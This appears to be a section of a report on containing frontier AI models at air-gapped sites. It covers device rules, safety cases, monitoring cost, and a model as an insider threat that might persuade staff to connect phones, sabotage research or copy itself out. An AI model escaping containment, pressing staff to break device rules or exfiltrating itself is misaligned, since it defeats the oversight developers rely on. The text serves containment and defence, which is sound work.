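OpenAI's training environment still has the few outside connections that OpenAI needs for monitoring and testing. A model trying to get online is probably more likely to get out through a mistake in one of these connections than through somebody's phone. If a developer manages to close such connections, personal devices will be one of the few routes left, and the rules about phones will matter much more for containment than they do now.

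The September incident also shows the value of writing down what containment depends on. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For an air-gapped site, such a document would have to include the assumption that nobody brings in a working connection. The developer could support that assumption with evidence, such as how often guards caught testers carrying phones and how often the isolated computers' connection alarms went off.

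### A persuasive model makes staff part of the boundary

If a model behind an air gap can persuade someone who works with it to connect a laptop or carry out a file, containment depends on that person's judgement as well as on physical isolation.

Experiments on persuasion are a poor basis for estimating how often a model would talk staff at an isolated site into breaking a device rule, even though AI systems have already been more persuasive than people in some of them. Participants risk little by changing their minds in an experiment, while someone who connects a phone to an isolated machine could lose their job. Staff would also know that they were dealing with a model under test, and they could ask a colleague before doing anything.

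A capable model would have many opportunities to prompt someone to break a device rule. If 200 researchers each had ten conversations a day with it, 250 days a year, there would be 500,000 conversations a year. If one in 100,000 ended with somebody breaking a rule, it would happen five times a year. The model would not have to lie or have a hidden aim. It might correctly report that an experiment had failed because a software package was missing, and a tired researcher with a deadline might use a phone to bring the package in.

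For this reason, people who work with the model every day should not be the ones who grant exceptions. A request to bring in a laptop could go to a security officer who has never used the model and who sees a short form instead of the model's own explanation. Guards at the door also help because they have no stake in the experiments, but filling the USB ports with epoxy is better still.

### The model as an insider

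The SL5 draft standard describes misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. The first version contains no measures specifically against them. Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to deal with the threat more directly, and for now they rely on the overlap between defences against models and defences against states.

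The overlap is weakest in the rules about staff. In the draft, vetting for the highest clearances includes interviews with the person and their references, and the person's obligations continue after they leave. A developer can't interview a new model's references or enforce a contract against it. Evaluations and monitoring have to replace vetting, and both take substantial resources. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

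Unlike a human insider, a model also cannot carry a device or photograph a screen, so it needs a person who is either careless or willing to help. But it may be able to read far more of the site's files than any one employee, and it can work all night. A thief could ask it to pick out the ten most valuable lines of code, then capture them in one photograph. Limits on how many documents each person opens would miss this unless they also covered what the model reads on that person's behalf.

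Developers increasingly use models to review code and approve routine requests, and a site with a two-person rule might let a model act as the second reviewer for files that leave on removable media. Two copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults, so if one copy prepares a request and another approves it, the request has not been checked independently. At least one of the two reviewers should be a person, ideally one who did not ask for the transfer.
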